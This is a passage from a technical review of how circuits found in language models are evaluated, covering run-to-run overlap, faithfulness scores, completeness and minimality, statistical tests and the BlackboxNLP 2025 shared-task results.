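The two circuits share about twice as many edges as the roughly 46 expected for random circuits of the same sizes, although Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. In 20 runs with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, which is a larger common core than the low overlap suggests. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20. Those 11 edges alone achieve more than 90% accuracy.

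Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three edges that still reach 86.7%. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and from that head to the output. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. But the prompts come in two types, depending on which name is first, and for each type separately they found sparse working circuits that avoid the three edges. They therefore argue that even these edges are not essential. Whether the model needs this core depends on whether IOI counts as one task or two.

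The three-edge circuit may not show how the model normally does the task. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative head, which normally works against the correct name. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head should attend to all positions equally. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses the names it attends to would suppress "John" more. The model would then get the right answer through a shortcut created by zero ablation, although Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

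Experiments with other methods suggest that stricter tests leave less room for alternatives. The table shows how closely repeated runs on IOI agree. The DiscoGP runs differ only in their random starting point, the ACDC runs only in the order the algorithm visits heads within each layer, and the Edge Pruning runs only in their random seed. Edge Pruning, like DiscoGP, learns which edges to keep. The last column is the number of edges found in every run divided by the average circuit size.

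| Method | Ablation | What the circuit should preserve | Average edges | Edges in every run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | Zero | Correct answer | 987 | 20 | 2% |
| ACDC | Zero | Output distribution | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| ACDC | Resample | Output distribution | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| Edge Pruning | Resample | Correct answer | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning | Resample | Output distribution | 499 | 226 | 45% |

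The number of shared edges can only fall as runs are added, so comparisons within a method are safer than comparisons between methods. ACDC runs agree much more under resample ablation than under zero ablation, and Edge Pruning runs agree much more when the circuit must preserve the whole output distribution than when it must preserve only the correct answer. All five cases show non-uniqueness, but the most extreme figures come from the cases with the weakest requirements.

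How much two circuits agree also depends on what one compares. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a formal proof, and compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits overlapped little in their connections but heavily in their ten top-ranked attention heads. Much of the overlap in heads came from how ties were broken, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores. For example, if the same 20 heads tie for ten places in both models, always taking the lowest-numbered heads gives an overlap of 100%, while choosing at random gives about five shared heads, a Jaccard overlap of about one third.

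### How far training in the circuit helps

One way to address these problems is to use networks like those in InterpBench, where the parts outside the circuit are meant to be inert, so that no alternative circuit can run through them. Gupta and colleagues report that this largely works for single nodes. In their 16 main models, resample-ablating a node outside the circuit never changes more than 9% of outputs, and in most models it changes none. Mean ablation gives almost the same result.

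The guarantee is weaker for other ablations. In the trained version of X-Proportion, zero-ablating one node outside the circuit changes 43% of outputs. In another model, which compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens, zero-ablating the median outside node changes 75%. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable, but they also acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

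Ablating all the outside nodes together is a harder test. When all of them are replaced with their means, seven of the 14 classification models fall below 90% accuracy. The trained X-Proportion model's accuracy falls to zero with a tolerance of 0.05 from the original output, and reaches 84% only with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many nodes at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. The tolerance may also contribute, because nodes that each shift the answer by less than 0.05 count as inert when ablated separately but can shift it by more together. For the 69 models added later, training ablated a random half of the outside nodes at a time, which should make it harder for those nodes to compensate for one another.

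Training with swaps between inputs cannot settle the status of X-Proportion's positional edge either, because the positions are the same in every input. A trained-in reference circuit is much safer than a hand-made one for comparing methods, but it comes from networks whose designers made one circuit stand out. A high score on those networks therefore does not show that GPT-2 has a single IOI circuit.

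Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it can be useful for predicting or controlling a model even if others would do as well. This position is reasonable for someone using a circuit but less helpful for someone scoring one against a single reference circuit, because a useful circuit can get a very low score.

### What a benchmark should state

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their ablation procedure precisely and consider exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform. For a reference circuit, that means stating at least:

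- what counts as a node and an edge, including whether the graph separates token positions or a head's query, key and value inputs
- which inputs define the task and, for resample ablation, how each is paired with another
- which ablation decides membership, whether it acts on nodes or edges, and how large a change in which output measure counts
- how the key was made and which components nobody tested, so that scores can leave those out instead of counting them as wrong
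- whether anyone has looked for other circuits that pass the same test, and how much they overlap with the key.

The definition of the reference circuit for X-Proportion could be very short. The graph has one node per component, the inputs are random strings of a fixed length, and an edge belongs in the circuit if resampling its value from another such string changes the output. This definition gives three edges, or four if the test sets the edge's value to zero instead of resampling it.

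## Faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Several formulas share the name, and the same circuit can get an excellent or a poor score depending on how the experimenter ablates and averages.

### Four definitions

Let F be the full model's task score, such as its logit difference on IOI. Let C be the score of the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and A the score with the whole model ablated. The main forms of faithfulness are:

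- absolute difference = |F − C|
- percentage recovered = 100 × C / F
- normalised faithfulness = (C − A) / (F − A)
- KL divergence = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

In the last formula, p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness on IOI as the absolute difference. Miller and colleagues use the percentage, which they call logit difference recovered, and Mueller and colleagues use the normalised form in MIB. The table shows what particular values mean, assuming F is positive and larger than A.

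| Score | 0 | 1 | Above 1 | Below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | Same task score as the full model | Off by one unit, such as one logit | Off by more than one unit | Impossible |
| Percentage recovered (1 = 100%) | No preference between the two answers | Same task score as the full model | Stronger preference for the right answer than the full model's | Preference for the wrong answer |
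| Normalised faithfulness | No better than ablating everything | Same task score as the full model | Overshoots the full model | Further from the full model than ablating everything |
| KL divergence | Identical output probabilities | If the model is certain of a word, the circuit gives it 37% | Larger mismatch | Impossible |

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. The absolute difference is 1 and the percentage recovered is 75%. Normalised faithfulness also depends on A. If the replacement values come from prompts with three unrelated names, A might be 0, which again gives 0.75. If they come from a prompt where the two names have swapped roles, A might be −4, which gives 7/8, or about 0.88. In that case, even a circuit with a logit difference of 0 has a normalised faithfulness of 0.5.

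KL divergence reflects changes that don't affect the logit difference. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 10% and all other words 20%, while the circuit gives them 35%, 5% and 60%. "Mary" is seven times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit recovers 100% of it. The KL divergence is 0.33, because the combined probability of the two names falls from 80% to 40%. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the circuit should explain the choice between the names or the whole prediction.

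KL divergence can also become infinite when rounding turns very small probabilities into exact zeros. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports this problem with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, even at double precision.

### Averaging over prompts

A faithfulness score usually covers many prompts, and the order of averaging and dividing can change it a great deal. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's mean by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

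The ratio of means is an average of the percentages weighted by the model's logit difference on each prompt, so the prompt with a logit difference of 4 counts forty times as much as the one with 0.1. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally, even though the 500% comes from an error of only 0.4 logits and the 75% from an error of 1 logit.

Averaging first has a different weakness, since errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's logit difference is 4 on both prompts and the circuit's is 0 on one and 8 on the other, both methods give 100%, and the absolute difference between the means is 0. The mean of the absolute differences is 4, so it's worth reporting alongside either percentage.

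### Testing the IOI circuit in different ways

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. They ablated nodes instead of edges, and computed the replacement means from about seven prompts per template. They also specified the token positions at which each head belongs to the circuit, and ablated the head at all others. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and found that the score was sensitive to all of them:

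- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Resampling values instead of using means lowered it. The drop was statistically clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions Wang and colleagues specified, consistently lowered it.
- Using more prompts to compute the means steadily raised it.
- The circuit scored higher on prompts where the correct name comes second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than on prompts where it comes first.
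- Taking the mean of the percentages instead of the ratio of the means raised it substantially.

The result for edges at the specified positions is the most awkward, because it is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues proposed. On the median prompt, the circuit recovers well over 100%. Edge ablation also cuts connections that the circuit excludes between its own heads. Those connections may normally reduce the logit difference, which could explain the high score. A score above 100% should count as a mismatch if the circuit is meant to explain the model's behaviour.

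Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Some studies run the model on the original prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit. Others run it on a different prompt and restore the original values inside the circuit. In the second kind of test, the restored signals can travel along edges outside the circuit, so a good score does not show that the circuit's own edges are enough.

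The ablation method also changes which scores count as bad. In another task, Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives an accuracy of about one third, as expected from guessing. Resample-ablating it gives 0%, because the second prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model answers with that athlete's sport. A circuit with 20% accuracy would therefore be worse than the fully ablated model under mean ablation but better under resample ablation.

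Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) respond to this sensitivity in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* by reporting six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score. They credit Miller and colleagues with showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, but Miller and colleagues' experiments show only that the scores of particular circuits change.

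### Variation between prompts

Even with a fixed procedure, faithfulness varies widely from prompt to prompt. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme values mostly come from dividing by a small number. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of normalised faithfulness from 1, for GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, to rule out the effect of a shared circuit suiting some prompts better than others. Most prompts from the template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. High values tended to occur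 where the denominator, F − A, was close to zero, and on those prompts the undivided gap |F − C| tended to be small.

They also explain why circuits of the same size do relatively worse on these prompts. When the model's overall response is weaker, the contribution of the most important edges shrinks more than that of the many minor ones. Suppose the top edges contribute 9 and the rest 1 on one prompt, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. A circuit made of the top edges recovers 90% of the response on the first prompt and 60% on the second, although the gap between the circuit and the full model falls from 1 to 0.4.

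Scores for single prompts can also get much worse as a circuit grows. In one case, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues therefore also report "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the worst value among all tested circuits of a given size or larger. This keeps a lucky result at one size from making a method look good.

Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts largely benign. This is convincing for the most extreme percentages, which small denominators can explain. But small denominators cannot explain all of the variation, because KL divergence also varies a lot and doesn't divide by the model's effect.

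### The worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which published circuits fail. They tested the circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, in which a small model predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values and computed the KL divergence for all one million pairs.

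| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst cases often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases took their replacement values from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though that word did not appear in the original prompt.

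The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases. These cases combined a late year, such as 94, with replacement values from a prompt ending in 01. Few two-digit numbers are above 94 and nearly all are above 01, so a large divergence is unsurprising.

The averages are high too. If the full model were certain of a word, a KL divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 0.6%. Two differences between the tests may explain how the circuit can still recover 87% of the logit difference. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the logit difference covers two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also mixed prompts freely, so the replacement values could come from a prompt with a different place and object, while the original pairs differed only in the names. This makes their test harder,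 and some of the failures may reflect the pairing more than the circuit.

The measured worst case also depends on how many prompts the experimenter tries. With 59 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the largest divergence is at least as high as the true 95th percentile, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. Reaching the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299 samples. The million pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples to be cautious. More samples cannot cover prompts that the template cannot produce, and their IOI data had only eight objects.

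### Circuits that change with the data

In these tests the circuit stays the same and the prompts change. But a discovery method may return a different circuit when run on different prompts, and a single faithfulness score cannot measure this variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured it for EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, found a circuit on each and compared the circuits.

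On average, two such circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56, and the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Paraphrasing the prompts seemed to matter less, with an overlap of 0.80 and disagreement on 15% of inputs. But the averages do not cover the same tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and circuits for that task were often unfaithful.

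Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So an edge near the cut-off can easily enter or leave the circuit when the data change. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled runs, and tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

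Wu and colleagues reduced the part that comes from estimation with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then adds the products. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and from 3 to 4 in the next, where the gradient is 5. The output changes by 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, which is also CEAP's score. EAP-IG's score is the average gradient, 3, times the total change, 4, or 12. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits agreed with each other at least about as well as EAP-IG's did, and often better, with similar faithfulness.

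CEAP does not remove the differences between templates. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap after paraphrasing, but both results can hold because circuits for single prompts can differ even when circuits from averaged scores agree. Averaging edge scores over a mixed dataset may hide differences in how the model handles the templates.

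*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says in its conference abstract that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible, but in the full paper it says only that this may be challenging. The weaker claim better fits the experiments, which cover a handful of simple tasks. Either way, researchers should report faithfulness separately for each template.

### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

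A score for one circuit is a poor way to compare discovery methods, because a method can usually improve it by including more edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure normalised faithfulness f at their ten fixed circuit sizes and plot it against the share of edges k. They then compute two areas:

- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk
- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

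In practice they join the ten points with straight lines. Higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0.

Suppose one method has a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and another has 1.0. The first has a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2, and the second has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0. The first method therefore wins on CPR and loses on CMD. (A real curve has to return to 1 at the end, where the circuit is the full model.)

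Both scores exist because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR is suited to finding the components that help the model do the task well, so leaving out components that work against the right answer improves the CPR score. Mueller and colleagues explain that CMD is suited to finding a circuit that behaves like the model, including where the model fails. CMD is therefore more relevant for understanding what the model does.

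Both areas give little weight to small circuits, because half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges and only a tenth lies below 10%. Randomly chosen circuits on IOI in GPT-2 have a CMD of 0.75, as they would if they recovered nothing until half the edges were included and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% onwards would have a CMD of only 0.03, but it would be useless to someone looking for a circuit of a few hundred edges in GPT-2 Small. Papers that report either score should also show the full curve.

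### Results of the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used these scores in a 2025 competition, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team combined existing methods. Its parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, and its sequential ensemble uses the results of EAP-IG as the starting point for Edge Pruning. Its hybrid averages all four sets of scores. A second team improved the selection of edges, for example by removing those whose estimated effect changes sign when the data are resampled. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

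The table shows results for IOI on the private test set, with three existing methods for comparison.

| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 1.71 |
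| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The two scores in a row cannot come from the same circuits. On any one curve, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 2.43 would imply a CMD of at least 1.43. The circuits probably differ because edge scores have a sign. Choosing the most positive edges gives circuits that strongly favor the right answer, while choosing the largest scores of either sign gives circuits that resemble the model. A method that does well in both columns therefore has useful edge scores, but it has not found one circuit that meets both goals.

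Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR on GPT-2 and ties for the best on Qwen-2.5, while improved edge selection does especially well on CMD. The leading methods have similar CMD scores on IOI, and a gap of 0.01 means little without error bars. Differences are larger on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, improved edge selection had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Results can also transfer poorly between models. Path scoring is among the best methods on GPT-2 but one of the worst on Qwen-2.5.

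### Whether ablation is a fair test

One objection to all of these scores is that ablation changes the inputs to the retained components. A low faithfulness score may mean that the circuit is missing something, or that ablation gave its components inputs they never normally receive.

Suppose a component in the circuit outputs a + b − 5, or zero if that is negative. The signal a comes from the circuit, while b comes from outside it and is 4 on every prompt. If a is 3, the output is 2. Setting b to zero reduces the output to zero, so the circuit appears to fail, even though b carries no information about the prompt. Mean or resample ablation would leave b at 4 and the output at 2.

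The usual defence of resample ablation, which MIB repeats, is that every substituted value occurs on some real input. However, the combination of substituted and original values may not occur on any real input. Suppose a and b both carry the name that occurs twice in an IOI prompt, and a later component relies on their agreement. Resampling only b from a prompt with other names gives that component two different names, which may never happen in an ordinary run. Using a second prompt that is very similar to the first keeps more of the other signals unchanged, but it does not prevent this mismatch, because the name still has to differ.

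InterpBench models lose accuracy when all the nodes outside their circuits are mean-ablated together. This suggests that combinations of ablated nodes matter, but it does not show how often resampling causes the same problem. Still, low faithfulness under both mean and resample ablation is stronger evidence against a circuit than low faithfulness under zero ablation alone.

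## Completeness and minimality

A circuit can reproduce the full model's behaviour and still leave out parts that the model can use. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. A circuit without these backup heads can be faithful, but it wrongly predicts that this ablation ruins the behaviour. A faithful circuit can also contain parts it does not need, and the extreme case is the whole model, which always matches its own behaviour.

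Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria, completeness and minimality. Let F(X) be the average task score when everything outside X is ablated, and let M \ K be the model M without the parts in K.

- A circuit C is complete if |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C. This difference is the incompleteness score for K.
- C is minimal if, for every part v in C, there is some set K of other parts of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. This difference is the minimality score of v.

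Suppose a model has three nodes. Node A does one half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half. The score is 1 if both halves get done and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A, B₁} has four subsets to check:

| Removed (K) | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is faithful but incomplete. Removing B₁ breaks the circuit but not the model. Adding B₂ makes the circuit complete, and the larger circuit is also minimal. Removing only B₁ from it doesn't change the score, but removing B₁ after B₂ lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the definition of minimality didn't include the set K, B₁ and B₂ would both look unnecessary.

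Completeness must hold for every subset K of the circuit, so one failing subset refutes it, and confirming it requires checking them all. Minimality is much easier to satisfy because each part of the circuit needs only one suitable K.

### Searching the subsets of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, while the version with 1,041 edges has about 10³¹³. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets K of the heads at random, by removing whole classes of heads, and by running a greedy search for high incompleteness scores. At each step, the search drew ten random heads from those left in the circuit and added one of them to K. They describe this step as maximising the incompleteness score, but the pseudocode in their appendix maximises the change in the circuit's own score.

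Random subsets of heads and whole classes gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. These sets mix heads from different classes. One consists of two heads that copy names, two that help detect the repeated name, and one that feeds information to those detectors. Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing in these cases.

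A 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup and negative heads, among others, serves as a comparison. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differs by 0.46. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the worst case found by greedy search was about equally bad for both circuits. A report on completeness should therefore include both the average over random subsets and the worst case, along with the number of subsets tried, since a longer search can only raise the worst-case score.

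For minimality, Wang and colleagues usually let K be the other heads in the same class as v. For example, removing all four heads that steer attention away from "John" leaves a logit difference of 0.24. Removing the other three but keeping head 10 in layer 8 leaves 1.01, so that head's minimality score is 0.77, or 22% of the model's logit difference. Scores across the circuit range from about 1% to 37%. Wang and colleagues count even 1% as a nontrivial effect, but they have no score from an irrelevant head to compare it with.

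### Ablating the circuit itself

A cheaper measure removes the circuit from the model and scores what is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

complement score = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. This is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit's complement, meaning everything outside the circuit. Papers usually call it completeness, although the ideal value is 0. The convention is still in use, for example in *Sparse Transformer* (2026).

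*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied this measure to circuits of SAE latents for subject-verb agreement. Ablating only a few latents from such a circuit removed the model's ability to do the task. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern for Pythia-70M, where a similar drop required ablating hundreds of neurons. Completeness also depends on the ablation method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), mean ablation led to much more complete circuits than resample ablation, even though good scores were easier to get with resampling.

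The complement score covers only the last row of the table above, where K is the entire circuit, and faithfulness covers the first. The circuit {A, B₁} has a perfect faithfulness of 1. It also has a perfect complement score of 0, because B₂ cannot do the task without A. Its incompleteness appears only when we remove B₁ and keep A.

Node A on its own also has a complement score of 0, so a circuit can score perfectly while lacking most of the mechanism. The first MLP in GPT-2 Small may be a real example. The model can hardly do IOI without it, so almost any circuit that includes it would appear complete. A low complement score is good evidence that the model needs something in the circuit, so "necessity" would be a better name for what it measures than "completeness".

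### Counterexamples to the definitions

Wang and colleagues' definitions can also give odd results. Niels and Iván constructed several small examples in a LessWrong post from a 2023–24 research training programme.

One model resembles the model with A, B₁ and B₂, except that B₁ normally suppresses B₂. The circuit {A, B₁} contains everything that is active on an ordinary input, yet it is incomplete. The definition fails here if "used to perform the task" means used in an undamaged model. Niels and Iván regard including backups as a design decision that one can argue for or against. The backups clearly belong in a circuit meant to predict what happens after an edit to the model, but they may not belong in one meant to describe an ordinary run.

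In another example, node A does the whole task, and two further nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. With zero ablation, removing just one of the two spoils the answer. This breaks three assumptions:

- An incomplete circuit lacks something. The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete. The definition includes the case where K is empty, so every unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra part.
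- If no single part is dispensable, no group is. The circuit {A, +1, −1} is minimal because removing any one node ruins the score, but +1 and −1 can go together at no cost. Niels and Iván suggest testing every subset instead of single nodes, which brings back the exponential search.
- A part that changes the score is a part the circuit needs. In {A, −1}, the −1 node has a high minimality score because the circuit works much better without it.

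The two negative heads in the IOI circuit have minimality scores of 22% and 26%, higher than those of most other heads, but removing them raises the logit difference. A signed score would distinguish them from heads that help.

The example also shows that minimality depends on how finely one divides the graph into nodes. If +1 and −1 form one node, that node can be removed, so the full circuit is not minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the circuit minimal, although one would expect a finer graph to expose more unnecessary parts. Mean or resample ablation would leave both constants in place, so neither node would seem to matter. But Niels and Iván note that similar problems arise when the outputs are only nearly constant, and that mean ablation does not completely remove these problems.

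### Testing circuits against chance

None of these scores comes with a threshold for "small" or "large". Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced thresholds with statistical tests, none of which requires a search over subsets. Three of them take an ideal property as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict it:

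- Equivalence: the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the model's score on an input is statistically independent of its normal score on that input.
- Minimality: removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of random comparisons.

The minimality test needs irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path from the embedding to the output, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. They assume the added path is irrelevant, but this can be false if the circuit is incomplete, because the path may run through something the circuit was missing.

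Two further tests compare the whole circuit with random ones. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, and the circuit passes if the data reject it:

- Sufficiency: the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time.
- Partial necessity: ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time.

Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks through the graph from the embedding to the output, collecting paths until the circuit has the required number of edges. They draw 100 such circuits per test, and the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them at a 5% significance level.

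The tests covered two networks compiled by Tracr and four circuits from trained models. One of the four circuits performs induction, which means repeating what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
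| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Disputed |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The docstring result is disputed because the main text lists that circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, since their scores are identical to the full model's.

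A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if its scores are close to the model's. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but doesn't measure by how much, so a circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model would fail. A circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit outscores the model on 24% of prompts, and the induction circuit does so on 3%.

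The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the test can miss a dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it does. The induction dataset also has only 40 sequences, and the tests of that circuit used zero ablation, while those of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring used resample ablation.

In minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every IOI head matters, because they could ablate other heads before testing each one. Shi and colleagues remove each edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so two edges that can substitute for each other would both look unnecessary.

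Shi and colleagues also found that for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when they used resample ablation, but not when they used zero ablation. They concluded that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit. This result is also a problem for the complement score, which treats the fully ablated model as the floor. If ablating the circuit lowers the task score below that floor, the complement score is negative, and its distance from 0 no longer measures how much of the task the rest of the model can still do.

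### How hard random circuits are to beat

In tests of sufficiency, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, even though the IOI circuit has only about 3% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a task depends on 100 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains them all only about 0.003% of the time. Beating random circuits shows that the choice of edges is not arbitrary, which is a low bar for a circuit found by measuring effects on the same task.

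Random controls remain common. Seth and colleagues include matched baselines in their toolkit, and Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses random subgraphs with as many edges as the circuit. Khadka trained a single policy by reinforcement learning to prune edges from GPT-2 Small, then applied it to seven tasks it had not been trained on. The validity checks were:

- necessity, which ablates the circuit and should give a score near 0
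- specificity, which replaces the circuit with a random subgraph of equal size and should also give a score near 0
- recovery of the components named in earlier studies.

Necessity scores were between −0.05 and 0.04, and specificity was 0.00 on every task. For the six tasks with published components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components. The specificity result is not very informative, because the circuits have between 480 and 1,175 of roughly 32,000 edges, and a random subgraph that small would almost certainly break any mechanism. A stricter control would draw random edges from the 3,000 candidates that Khadka preselected by estimated effect, or replace only a tenth of the circuit's edges. Component recovery is more informative, but as a form of recall it does not penalise extra edges.

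### Completeness and recall

Computing recall against a reference circuit doesn't require a search over subsets. In the three-node example, {A, B₁} is missing the backup, which lowers its node recall to 2/3.

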